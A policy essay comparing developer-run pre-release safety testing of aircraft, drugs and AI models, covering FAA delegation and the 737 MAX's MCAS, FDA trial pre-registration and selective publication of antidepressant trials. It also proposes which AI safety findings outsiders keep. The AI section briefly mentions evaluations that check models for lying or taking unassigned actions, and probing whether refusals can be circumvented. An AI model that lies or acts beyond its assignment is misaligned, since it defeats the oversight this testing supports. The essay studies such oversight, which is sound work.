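# Safety testing by the developer before release: conflicts of interest in aircraft, drug and AI approval

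## Who tests aircraft, drugs and AI models before release

Safety testing before release is meant to find a new product's dangers while few people outside the company are exposed to them. In the United States, the companies that make aircraft and drugs do most of this testing on their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then examines the results for aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does so for drugs. Both agencies check some of the results themselves, and both have approval power, which means they can by law keep a product off the market until they accept the evidence. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models also test them before release, but no US agency has approval power over those models.

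The sponsor is the company that develops a product, runs or pays for its tests, and applies for approval. Aviation lawyers call it the "applicant", and in AI it is usually called the "developer". A sponsor cannot sell the product until it is approved, and it also produces most of the evidence for that approval. Much of the regulation of aircraft and drugs is meant to manage this conflict of interest.

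### An aircraft design, from application to type certificate

The FAA's public outline, *How it Works* (2026), divides the approval of an aircraft design into seven phases, each with separate duties for the company and the agency. The company first briefs the FAA on its design and applies for a type certificate, the formal approval of that design. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the application to include only a three-view drawing and whatever preliminary data exist.

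The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of application, and an airliner's application stays valid for five years. If the design has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the agency writes special conditions that require an equivalent level of safety.

The company plans the tests. It drafts certification plans that state, for each regulation, whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA evaluates these plans and decides what is acceptable. To fly a design that is not yet certified, the company can get an experimental certificate. The FAA issues these case by case for research and development, as Elias explains in a report for Congress, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

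The company also runs the tests. The eCFR's *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests* requires it to make every inspection and test necessary to determine compliance, and to let the FAA make its own. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, nobody may alter the aircraft after the company shows that it matches the design and before the FAA tests it. The flight-test rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the company to fly its own test programme first and submit the results, which its test pilot must sign if the aircraft is an airliner. The company then makes any further flight tests the FAA finds necessary.

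At the end, the company certifies in writing that it has complied. The FAA makes findings of compliance, which are formal decisions that the design meets a particular requirement, but it lets some company employees make findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation. If the design meets the rules and no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, the company is entitled to the certificate. Certifying a new type takes five to nine years, according to the FAA. The FAA then issues a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft.

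The company pays for its prototypes, engineers and test flights. The FAA's certification service has its own budget, which was about $260 million a year when Elias wrote.

### A drug, from laboratory to pharmacy

A drug company works for longer without the regulator. According to an archived FDA page, chemists make and test hundreds of compounds, sometimes thousands, to find one that works without serious side effects. The company then tests the promising ones on animals. It doesn't have to involve the FDA until it wants to give the drug to people.

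At that point the sponsor files an investigational new drug application. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, a primer last updated in 2018, lists its contents: the proposed study design, the animal data, the lead investigator's qualifications, and the disease and patients the drug is meant for. The sponsor also needs written approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks that volunteers will know the drug is experimental and that the risks to them are necessary and as small as possible. Trials may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

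Phase I trials mainly test dose and acute side effects in a small number of volunteers. Phase II and Phase III trials test both safety and effectiveness in larger groups of patients. In a typical Phase III trial, patients are randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a control, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. Neither patients nor doctors know who received which until all the data are in. The sponsor designs each trial and sets out the plan in a protocol, which is fixed before the trial starts. It then usually hires university researchers or contract research organisations (firms that run trials for a fee) to carry out the trial.

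The sponsor sends the results to the FDA in a new drug application, together with the proposed label and details of the factory. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists reviews the application. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* says the agency's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself". But the centre does some limited research, and its staff analyse samples and inspect plants. A standard review takes about ten months. The FDA estimates on the archived page that the whole course of study and testing takes eight and a half years on average.

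A drug's sponsor pays for its clinical trials and also pays the FDA a fee to review the application. Since 1992, these fees have funded part of the FDA's drug review. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4,682,003 in fiscal year 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) reported that the fee is slightly lower for fiscal year 2027.

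The FAA checks a design against a list of written requirements, while the FDA weighs benefit against risk for a particular group of patients. The FDA may therefore accept a side effect in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill. It can also decide how much proof is enough. For decades it generally expected two good trials. In February 2026, two FDA leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial with supporting evidence would be the norm. The FDA issued draft guidance by June, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

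### Why the sponsor does the testing

Drug companies were not always required to test their drugs. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required little more than honest labels. In 1937 the Massengill Company added a chemical to a sulfa drug to improve its taste. The chemical was toxic and killed at least 106 people, according to the law professor Marc Rodwin in *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs*. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required a company to show that a drug was safe and ask the FDA before selling it. If the FDA did not refuse within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

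The second change came after thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. A US application was pending at the time, and an FDA reviewer had serious reservations about the drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. The 1962 amendments required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's permission before testing them on people. The amendments also ended the 60-day default, so a company could no longer sell a new drug while the FDA was undecided. This put the burden of proof on the sponsor, since missing or ambiguous evidence now kept its drug off the market.

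Aviation has the same arrangement. A joint FAA and industry guide assigns full legal responsibility for compliance to the applicant.

Congress could have left the burden of proof on the sponsor and had someone else run the tests. It mostly has not, for three practical reasons.

Cost is probably the weakest reason for having developers test their own products, though it is the most obvious. Years of trials and test flights are expensive, and the company that stands to profit is a natural payer, but it can pay for a test without controlling it. Rodwin surveys proposals for the government to run drug trials or choose who runs them, and under most of these the company would still pay.

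Expertise is harder to get around. Elias counted about 1,350 staff in the FAA's certification service, overseeing about 1,600 manufacturers. The office in Seattle that mainly oversees Boeing's airliner business had about 40. An agency of that size can check engineering work but could not redo it. (One might reply that the agency is small because the companies do the work. That seems partly right, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to act this year.)

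Developers also test their own products because they have the prototypes, drawings and failed versions, and much early testing is how they find out what to build. Possession matters less later on. A drug sponsor can ship pills to an independent hospital much more easily than a manufacturer can hand over a half-finished airliner.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they must judge a product's safety and also stand to gain or lose from the verdict. An engineer whose bonus depends on an aircraft being certified has a conflict of interest even if all her judgements are sound, and an outsider usually can't tell from a judgement alone whether the bonus influenced it.

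The most familiar kind of conflict of interest is a financial stake in the result. A drug company that judges its own drug safe gets to sell it, which Rodwin calls a "fundamental conflict of interest".

Reviewing one's own work is a problem even when little money is involved. People tend to check a design using the same assumptions they made when creating it, and finding a fault means admitting a mistake. In aviation, whole companies review their own work. By Elias's count, 13 manufacturers had FAA authority in March 2021 to conduct type certification of their own products.

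Contract research organisations have no stake in the product and no part in designing it, but they depend on a sponsor that has both. The sponsor chooses and pays them, and they report to the sponsor, not the FDA. Rodwin argues that hiring outsiders does not remove the sponsor's influence, since a firm that wants the next contract has reason to please the client.

Conflicts of interest are distinct from fraud and honest error. Fraud is a deliberate act, such as inventing a patient, while honest error is an unintended mistake, such as misreading an instrument. Rodwin lists fraud, poor quality and bias as separate problems in drug trials since the FDA issued its trial standards in 1970, though he credits those standards with greatly improving the testing. Conflicts of interest do their most awkward damage through bias, because it doesn't require lying. A sponsor can choose a trial design that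 favors its drug and then report every number truthfully.

Rodwin cites a review by Joel Lexchin and colleagues, who found that company-sponsored studies were more likely than others to reach conclusions favourable to the sponsor. Bias may explain this, but companies may also be good at choosing which drugs deserve an expensive trial. The remedy for bias depends on how it arises. An inspector can catch invented patients and a second analyst can catch misread results, but both may miss a study design that favours the sponsor's drug.

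### How an AI developer tests a model

The large AI developers work from safety frameworks that they write themselves and can revise, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its framework, each company lists abilities it considers dangerous, for example in hacking or biology, and describes the safeguards it will add if a model turns out to have them.

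AI developers do most of the pre-release testing of their models themselves. Researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described in September 2026. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. If the results are worrying, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict access to it or postpone the release. The developer alternates between testing and fixing the model until it is ready to decide on release.

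Some developers also bring in outside evaluators, who may know more about a field such as biology and may think of tests that the company's staff did not. These evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's public release. Anthropic has announced a partnership in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside the company with employee-like access.

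When the model comes out, the developer often publishes a system card, a report on its evaluations. There is no common standard for what goes into one, and NPR found that companies sometimes give little detail about how they reached their results. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

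The developer then decides whether to release the model. In late September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a White House document with voluntary pledges, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the companies still make the release decision. So the company with the financial stake writes the standard, judges its own work against it, and employs or invites most of the people who might object. Aviation and medicine have the same conflicts of interest, but there an agency with no product to sell has to agree before anything goes on the market.

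### Which steps have no AI counterpart

The table sets out the steps that a US developer of AI models can do without.

| Step | Aircraft | Drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body sets the standard | FAA fixes the certification basis | FDA applies the statutory test of "substantial evidence" | None; the developer writes its own framework |
| Permission before risky testing | Experimental certificate | FDA has 30 days to object to human trials | None |
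| Regulator reviews the test plan | FAA evaluates the certification plans | FDA reviews the proposed study design | None |
| Regulator gets the underlying evidence | Test reports and computations | Raw data, analysis and results | None; the public gets a system card |
| Regulator can test or inspect for itself | Any ground or flight test it needs | Samples, factories and trial sites | None as a condition of release |
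| Release needs a yes from outside | Type certificate | Marketing approval | None |

The last row matters most because the others depend heavily on it. A sponsor hands over raw data and accepts an unwelcome flight test because it cannot sell its product otherwise. In this respect, an AI developer today is closer to a drug company of 1937 than to one of 1963, although it does far more testing than drug companies did in 1937.

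Every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate because manufacturing errors can occur. The lack of an equivalent for AI models is a less important gap, because copies of a model file are identical and such a certificate would have little to check. The surrounding software and safeguards can still differ between services.

Other gaps would be hard to fill even with a willing regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, compared FDA oversight with what general-purpose AI models would need and recommended requiring approval before they reach the market. It also found that the comparison is limited because the FDA judges a product for a stated use in a narrow context, and a general-purpose model has no such use. A drug's sponsor has to name the disease and the patients before the first human trial, and everything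 the FDA later decides about benefit and risk refers back to that choice.

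## Deciding which safety findings the developer may make itself

Approving an aircraft requires many separate findings of compliance, and the FAA doesn't have the staff to make them all. It has to choose which to make itself and which to leave to the manufacturer's employees. An AI regulator would face the same choice. Aviation regulators have about a century of experience with it, and investigators have examined one failure, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in unusual detail.

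### How a company employee comes to sign for the FAA

Federal aviation agencies relied on private individuals to help examine and test aircraft as early as the 1920s, according to Elias. In the 1940s they began to appoint designees, private persons who could give certain approvals on the government's behalf. The main kind of designee for design work is the designated engineering representative, who may be an independent consultant or one of the manufacturer's engineers.

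Each finding takes two steps. The company's engineers first show compliance with a particular requirement by producing a test report or an analysis. Someone acting for the FAA then examines this evidence and finds that it meets the requirement. Delegation changes only who takes the second step. A company employee then judges other employees' evidence and signs for the government. The FAA remains responsible for the result. It can reverse a designee's decision and can withdraw the designee's authority at any time.

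An FAA adviser observes an individual designee's work, reviews the paperwork and rates the designee. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company rather than an individual. The company sets up a unit of employees who make findings for the FAA. A company with long experience of delegation, such as Boeing, appoints the unit's members with little FAA involvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019) counted slightly more than 80 ODA holders.

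*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, puts Boeing's unit at about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had only 24 engineers, 6 of them senior, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of certification experts from the US and foreign aviation authorities that reported in October 2019. The unit therefore had about 60 members for each FAA engineer.

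ODA also changed who talked to whom. Individual designees had regularly dealt with a contact at the FAA. Under ODA, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the unit's members and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. The JATR found that this prevented "free communication of issues/concerns to the FAA", as the House Committee reports. (The pressure that managers put on unit members is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

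### Which findings the FAA keeps

The FAA reserves some decisions for its own staff and does not let designees make them. After the MAX crashes, the Transportation Secretary appointed a special committee of five aviation safety experts to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. Their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) lists the reserved decisions. Only FAA staff may approve departures from policy, new or unproven technologies, special conditions and exemptions, or decide whether a design that does not strictly comply with a rule is equally safe.

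The FAA has discretion beyond that list. At the start of a project, its staff review the company's certification plans and decide which to retain and which to delegate. They consider how critical each regulation is, how earlier versions of the aircraft have performed in service, and how good the company's past work has been. On a large project, they usually delegate more as the work goes on. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a House subcommittee in May 2019 that the aim was for companies to handle well-understood or low-risk designs so that the FAA could stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

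This approach can fail because it depends on someone recognising that a feature is new. The FAA makes that judgement early, and the Special Committee says information from Boeing was key to deciding which parts of the MAX needed direct FAA oversight. A dangerous function can therefore pass as routine if the company presents it as a variation on something familiar.

### The European alternative

The European Union starts by approving the company. Under Part 21, the EU regulation on aircraft design and production, a firm that wants a type certificate for an airliner must show that it is a capable design organisation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines the firm's procedures for controlling its design work, which must include an independent check of the evidence. A compliance verification engineer, an employee who did not produce the evidence, reviews and signs it.

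"Independent" here means independent of the author. The checker still works for the manufacturer, so the arrangement helps catch mistakes the author would overlook but does little about the employer's stake in the verdict. It does make clear whom the checker represents. A European checker signs for the company, which then declares that its design complies, whereas a member of Boeing's unit signs for the FAA while being paid by Boeing.

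EASA decides how much of the evidence to verify itself. Under Part 21's rule on its "level of involvement", it must estimate, for each group of compliance activities, how likely it is that a failure to comply has gone unnoticed and how much harm such a failure could do. It must consider how novel and complex the work is, how critical the design is, and how well the company has performed in that field. EASA can accept the remaining evidence without further verification.

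These criteria overlap with the FAA's but are more explicit, and the question about unnoticed failures seems to be the right one. It is hard to tell whether the European system catches more errors. The MAX case doesn't settle this because, as Elias explains, European countries generally accept FAA certification of American aircraft.

### The 737 MAX and its flight-control software

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX 8, a new version of the 737-800 with heavier and more efficient engines. The FAA treated it as an amendment to a type certificate it had first issued in 1967, so it examined only the changes and whatever they affected. The FAA approved the aircraft on March 8, 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total.

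Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a new function of the flight-control computer. The MAX's engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was unusually high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without any command from the pilots and was meant to do so only in manual flight with the flaps up. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

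On the Lion Air flight, the flight-control software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep it up. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, when a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log, and the next crew had no third pilot.

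#### What the safety assessment assumed

Boeing and the FAA expected an MCAS fault to look to pilots like "runaway stabilizer", a known failure in which the stabilizer moves by itself. Pilots train for that failure and have a checklist for it. Since a trained crew should be able to handle it, the assessment rated an MCAS fault as less hazardous than an ordinary runaway stabilizer.

That rating depended on how quickly a pilot would understand the problem. Boeing assumed this would take about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The House Committee describes a test scenario in which one of Boeing's test pilots took about 10 seconds, and the outcome was "catastrophic". In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, so the crews had more to interpret in the same few seconds.

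According to the Special Committee, Boeing's analysis considered an erroneous activation of MCAS throughout the range of flight conditions. Boeing and the FAA both flew tests with MCAS working normally and with it switched off. But FAA rules did not require them to test a mechanical failure combined with a human one, so no one had to measure how quickly ordinary pilots responded to a bad sensor reading and all the warnings it caused.

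#### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for a narrow set of high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS could move the stabilizer again after the pilots had corrected it. The early assessment was based on the original version, which was much weaker.

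A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's original application probably contributed to this, because it named 12 significant changes to the aircraft and put MCAS under an item called "system revisions". The House Committee also found that members of Boeing's unit several times knew of important safety matters on the MAX and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

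### How much of the MAX Boeing certified itself

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The House Committee takes these numbers from a timeline that the Department of Transportation OIG published in June 2020. The Special Committee used a slightly different list of 93 certification plans. The FAA delegated 35 of them at the start, or 38%, which is fairly close to the early share in the House Committee's count.

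Press accounts often say that Boeing certified 96% of its own work, but this figure matches neither count for the MAX. The nearest official figure is 94%, which the inspector general took from FAA data. It fairly describes the share of certification activities that four US manufacturers approved on their own aircraft in 2018, the year after the FAA approved the MAX. It does not measure how much of the work on the MAX Boeing certified itself.

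These percentages are not very informative about safety because they give a plan for a reshaped tailcone the same weight as a plan for the flight controls. Delegating 87% of the tasks might have been safe if the FAA had kept MCAS among the remaining 13%, but it did not. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, a trade-press account of the 2021 audit, reports that the plans delegated to Boeing by 2016 included those for the flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered MCAS.

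The FAA kept the safety finding on the flight controls for itself through several years of design review and discussion, and delegated it only late in the project. The Special Committee finds this timing reassuring. But MCAS became much more powerful in 2016, so most of those years of review must have concerned the weaker version. The FAA therefore delegated the finding at about the time when the system most needed to be re-examined.

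### The case for delegation, tested against the record

The Special Committee made the fullest defence of delegation after the crashes, calling the system "appropriate and effective" and warning against dismantling it. Its main argument was that FAA employees, though they often come from industry, lose touch with the latest technology once they work for a regulator, while designees use it every day. The industry's roughly 7,500 designees also far outnumber the FAA's certification staff. The committee argued that a system run wholly by FAA staff would fall behind the industry and delay useful inventions, including ones that improve safety.

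This is a convincing reason for company engineers to do the analysis, but a less convincing one for them to make the final decisions on the most dangerous features, since a small expert staff could keep those decisions for itself. The small size of the FAA's staff is also partly a political choice. In 2007 the agency asked for permission to charge certification fees, much as the FDA does for drug applications, and by 2019 Congress had still not granted it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

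Defenders also point to the safety record, which is very good. The Special Committee reports that air carrier deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. It credits better technology, training, procedures and oversight, so it's hard to say how much delegation contributed. The figures also describe US aviation, so they leave out deaths on foreign airlines flying American-designed aircraft abroad, as in both MAX crashes.

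The panel also concluded that the FAA had followed its process and had "acted appropriately" in deciding how closely to involve itself in each part of the MAX. The Department of Transportation OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but found that its limitations led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. It also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Much of the difference comes from the aims of the two reviews. The Transportation Secretary had asked the panel to review the process, not to evaluate the aircraft or the assumptions behind its assessments. The panel's approval therefore means that people followed the rules, but is little evidence that the rules were good enough.

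It is unclear whether FAA engineers would have caught the flaw if they had made the finding themselves. The JATR thought they would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known its details. But FAA staff, like Boeing, had accepted the comparison with runaway stabilizer. And after batteries on the Boeing 787 caught fire in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had missed the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed the omission in its own review.

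The case against delegation is narrower than the headlines suggested, because delegation did not create the faulty assumption about pilots, and a tired or badly informed regulator could have approved it too. But delegation did remove one of the few occasions on which an outsider might have questioned the assumption. Three unions representing FAA staff and other aviation workers had warned about this in February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX. They objected to plans to move effort from early review to audits after certification, which they thought unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' work, but they seem to have been right on this point.

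### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to Elias, the act repealed instructions Congress had given the FAA two years earlier to speed up certification and make full use of delegation. It also made it unlawful to interfere with the work of ODA unit members.

The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's unit that makes findings on the agency's behalf, a decision it had largely left to Boeing. Except for routine tasks, it also may not delegate a finding on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind that feature. If this second rule had applied in 2016, the FAA would have had to examine how pilots were expected to respond before it let Boeing certify the flight controls.

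The act also set up an expert panel on delegation at aircraft manufacturers. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA accepted them all, as it stated in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Progress on the inspector general's audit has been slower, with two of its 14 recommendations still open in June 2026. One is that the FAA should update its rule on changed designs to deal with new technology in old models.

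Boeing has kept its ODA, but the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In 2025 the FAA renewed the ODA for three years from June, and in September it let Boeing resume issuing these certificates, in alternate weeks with the FAA. Issuing them means checking that each aircraft matches the approved design. It does not involve design findings such as the one on MCAS, so returning this work to Boeing is weak evidence that the FAA now trusts it to make those findings.

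### A rule for dividing the findings

The FAA intended to certify anything new or safety-critical itself. MCAS was both, but Boeing still ended up certifying it. One reason is that the severity rating for an MCAS fault was based on the assumption that pilots would manage it, which made certifying the system seem suitable to delegate.

A regulator can avoid this by rating severity as though the developer's untested assumptions were false. It should ask what would happen if pilots did not recognise the fault in four seconds, and use that answer to decide who makes the finding. The rest of the rule is then fairly simple:

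- If a wrong finding could do little harm, the developer can make it, however new the feature is.
- If a wrong finding could do great harm, the developer should make it only when the test method is well established and someone has tested the assumptions behind it.
- Someone outside the company should make every other finding, using the developer's own tests where they are good enough.

The second case matters because a regulator that went by severity alone would keep far too many findings for itself. A broken wing would kill everyone on board, but engineers have been loading wings to breaking point for decades and know how to interpret the results. A company could reasonably make the finding that a wing is strong enough, with an occasional audit.

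The MAX case suggests two additions. A delegated finding should go back to the regulator when the developer changes what a feature can do or what it relies on. And the regulator should hand over a finding late in a project only for a reason it can write down, such as a test that confirmed an assumption. The Special Committee says the FAA delegated more of the MAX as it "grew more comfortable" with the design, but people tend to grow more comfortable with a design over time even without testing, and faster as a deadline approaches.

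Every safety finding rests on some assumption, so an anxious regulator could use this rule to keep every finding for itself. It helps to limit the rule to assumptions whose failure would move a finding from little harm to great harm. The developer knows best which assumptions these are and should have to list them.

### Three findings about an AI model

No US agency has the power to approve AI models, so none can reserve a safety finding for itself. A developer can still agree to let an outside evaluator make certain findings, and a future regulator would have to draw up its own list of findings to reserve. That list would have to be short. The FAA had five years to work through the MAX, but an AI developer may release a new model within weeks, and no outside body could review 93 plans in that time.

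**Dangerous biological ability.** Someone outside the company should decide whether a model gives a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer can still run most of the tests, since it has the model and the staff. Wrongly concluding that the model gives no serious help could lead to a great many deaths, and a developer cannot take back a model file it has published. The test methods are new, and the conclusion depends on assumptions that are hard to check, for example that written questions predict what a person could do in a laboratory, or that the testers drew out everything the model can do.

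**Refusal behaviour.** The developer can itself make some findings about refusal, but others should be left to someone else. It can judge whether a model declines to write insults, because a mistake would be embarrassing and fairly easy to correct. A mistake is far more serious when the developer relies on refusal to make a dangerous model safe to release. If the developer accepts that a model could explain how to make a biological weapon, on the ground that it will refuse to, the risk looks manageable only because the developer is counting on that refusal, much as the assessment of MCAS counted on pilots to correct a malfunction.

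Under the rule above, an outsider should rate that risk as though the refusals failed, and should keep responsibility for the finding until someone has tried hard to get round the refusals. The outsider should take that responsibility back if the developer later retrains the model or connects it to tools that let it do more than answer questions. After either change, the developer could be relying on test results for a weaker system, as Boeing did in 2016.

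The developer can make findings about spelling errors by itself. Spelling mistakes are easy to count, a wrong count harms almost nobody, and users will soon report whatever the developer missed. There are a few exceptions, such as a model that confuses two drugs with similar names, but that is better treated as a finding about medical accuracy. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, and an outside evaluator with that little time should not spend any of it on spelling.

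## Fixing the tests and pass marks in advance and reporting every result

A finding can't be more reliable than the tests behind it, no matter who signs it. A developer that runs twenty tests and shows the regulator only the best five can give a false picture of its product even if every number it reports is accurate. Drug and aviation regulators guard against this by deciding what each test will measure and what counts as a pass before anyone knows the results.

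### How true data can mislead

Suppose a company tests an antidepressant that does nothing. It scores the patients' mood on several questionnaires at several points in the trial, and by luck the patients on the drug do better on one questionnaire. If the company presents that questionnaire as the one that mattered, readers will not know how many results it had to choose from. The company can also lower the threshold for recovery, for example from a 50% fall in symptoms to 40%. Or it can run several trials and publish only those that went well.

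If an unsafe product has a 10% chance of passing any one version of a safety test by luck, and the versions are independent of each other, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten versions (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 22 versions, the chance is about 90%.

In practice, versions of a test resemble each other, so a product that fails one will tend to fail the next. The chance of passing at least one of ten versions would therefore be between 10% and 65%. Running ten versions does no harm if the developer reports all ten results, because one pass alongside nine failures should not mislead anyone.

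People who choose results in this way often believe they are being fair. Once they have the data, they can easily find a reason to think the flattering measure was the right one. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical testing, reports that Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial protocols from the 1990s with the resulting reports. Whether the trial researchers reported an outcome was related to whether it was statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone). The trial researchers denied suppressing data despite clear evidence that they had.

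### How drug regulators fix the plan

A drug trial's protocol names a primary endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the trial succeeded. For an antidepressant, this might be the change in patients' scores on one depression scale after eight weeks. The protocol also states how many patients will take part and how the company will analyse the data, including how it will account for patients who drop out. The company can measure other outcomes, but a good result on one of them does not normally make up for failure on the primary endpoint.

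The FDA sees the protocol before the trial starts. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes the agency's files as a registry and a results database. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application, then report the results by the methods it committed to and hand over the raw data.

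A sponsor can also ask the FDA to agree in writing to the design of an important trial, through a special protocol assessment. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can normally go back on the agreement only if it finds a substantial scientific problem relevant to the drug's safety or effectiveness. This also protects the sponsor, because the FDA generally cannot raise the pass mark after seeing a good result.

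The public sees much less of this. The FDA releases the minutes of its meetings with a sponsor only after it approves the drug, as Ulrich and Lurie (2025) explain in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*. Congress has partly made up for this by requiring public registration of trials. A 1997 law ordered the creation of a public database, now ClinicalTrials.gov, and required companies to register some of their trials there. The main association of medical journal editors later announced that its members would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. A 2007 law then added a duty to report results, though the detailed requirements apply only to studies completed since January 18, 2017.

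### How aviation fixes the standard

Aviation relies less on a plan for each test and more on a common standard. Most of the pass marks in a certification basis are set before the company has a prototype, and they are the same for any competitor that applies on the same day. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations requires an airliner's structure to withstand, for three seconds, 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

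The company's certification plans then name a means of compliance, or method of proof, for each requirement, and each one needs the FAA's acceptance. For a wing, this might be a load test on a complete airframe, or calculations backed by tests of smaller parts. If the wing breaks at 1.4 times the expected load, the company can strengthen it and try again, but it can't decide for itself that 1.4 was enough.

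Aviation has no public register of tests, and it probably needs one less than medicine does. A wing that is too weak will usually break again in the next test, so repeating the test is unlikely to produce a false pass. If the chance of a false pass is 0.1%, ten independent attempts raise it only to about 1%. Patients and the answers of an AI model vary far more than wings do, so repeated tests are more likely to produce a false pass for drugs and AI.

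A pass mark can be wrong even if nobody has changed it to fit a result. Boeing's four-second assumption about MCAS, for example, was in line with FAA guidance. Fixing a standard in advance stops a company from changing it when convenient, but someone still has to check that the standard is sound.

### What the FDA's files revealed about antidepressants

The FDA's files contain the results of all the trials in a drug's application, obtained by the methods the company committed to, while medical journals contain only what the company and the editors chose to publish. To compare the two, Turner and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They then searched for a published article on each trial.

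The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 3 were published as failures, 11 were published as successes, and the other 22 were not published. A doctor who read every published article would have seen positive results in 94% of the trials, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

In those 11 trials, the drug failed on the primary endpoint, and each article highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of the articles left out the failed endpoint, and two reported it less prominently.

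Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by a measure of how much patients vary. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, so the published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. The published trials alone had an effect size of 0.37 in the FDA's data, so roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from leaving trials out and 0.04 from how the articles presented the rest.

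Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. Rejection doesn't easily explain the 11 articles with a changed endpoint, because whoever wrote them had to make that change. The study provides less evidence about whether the drugs deserved approval, because the FDA had seen the failed trials and still approved all 12. Selective reporting misled doctors and patients, who did not have the protocols.

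#### The follow-up in 2022

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, using 30 trials of four newer drugs. They counted the older trials slightly differently, so the table has 37 unsuccessful trials, not 36.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
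| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported as such | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

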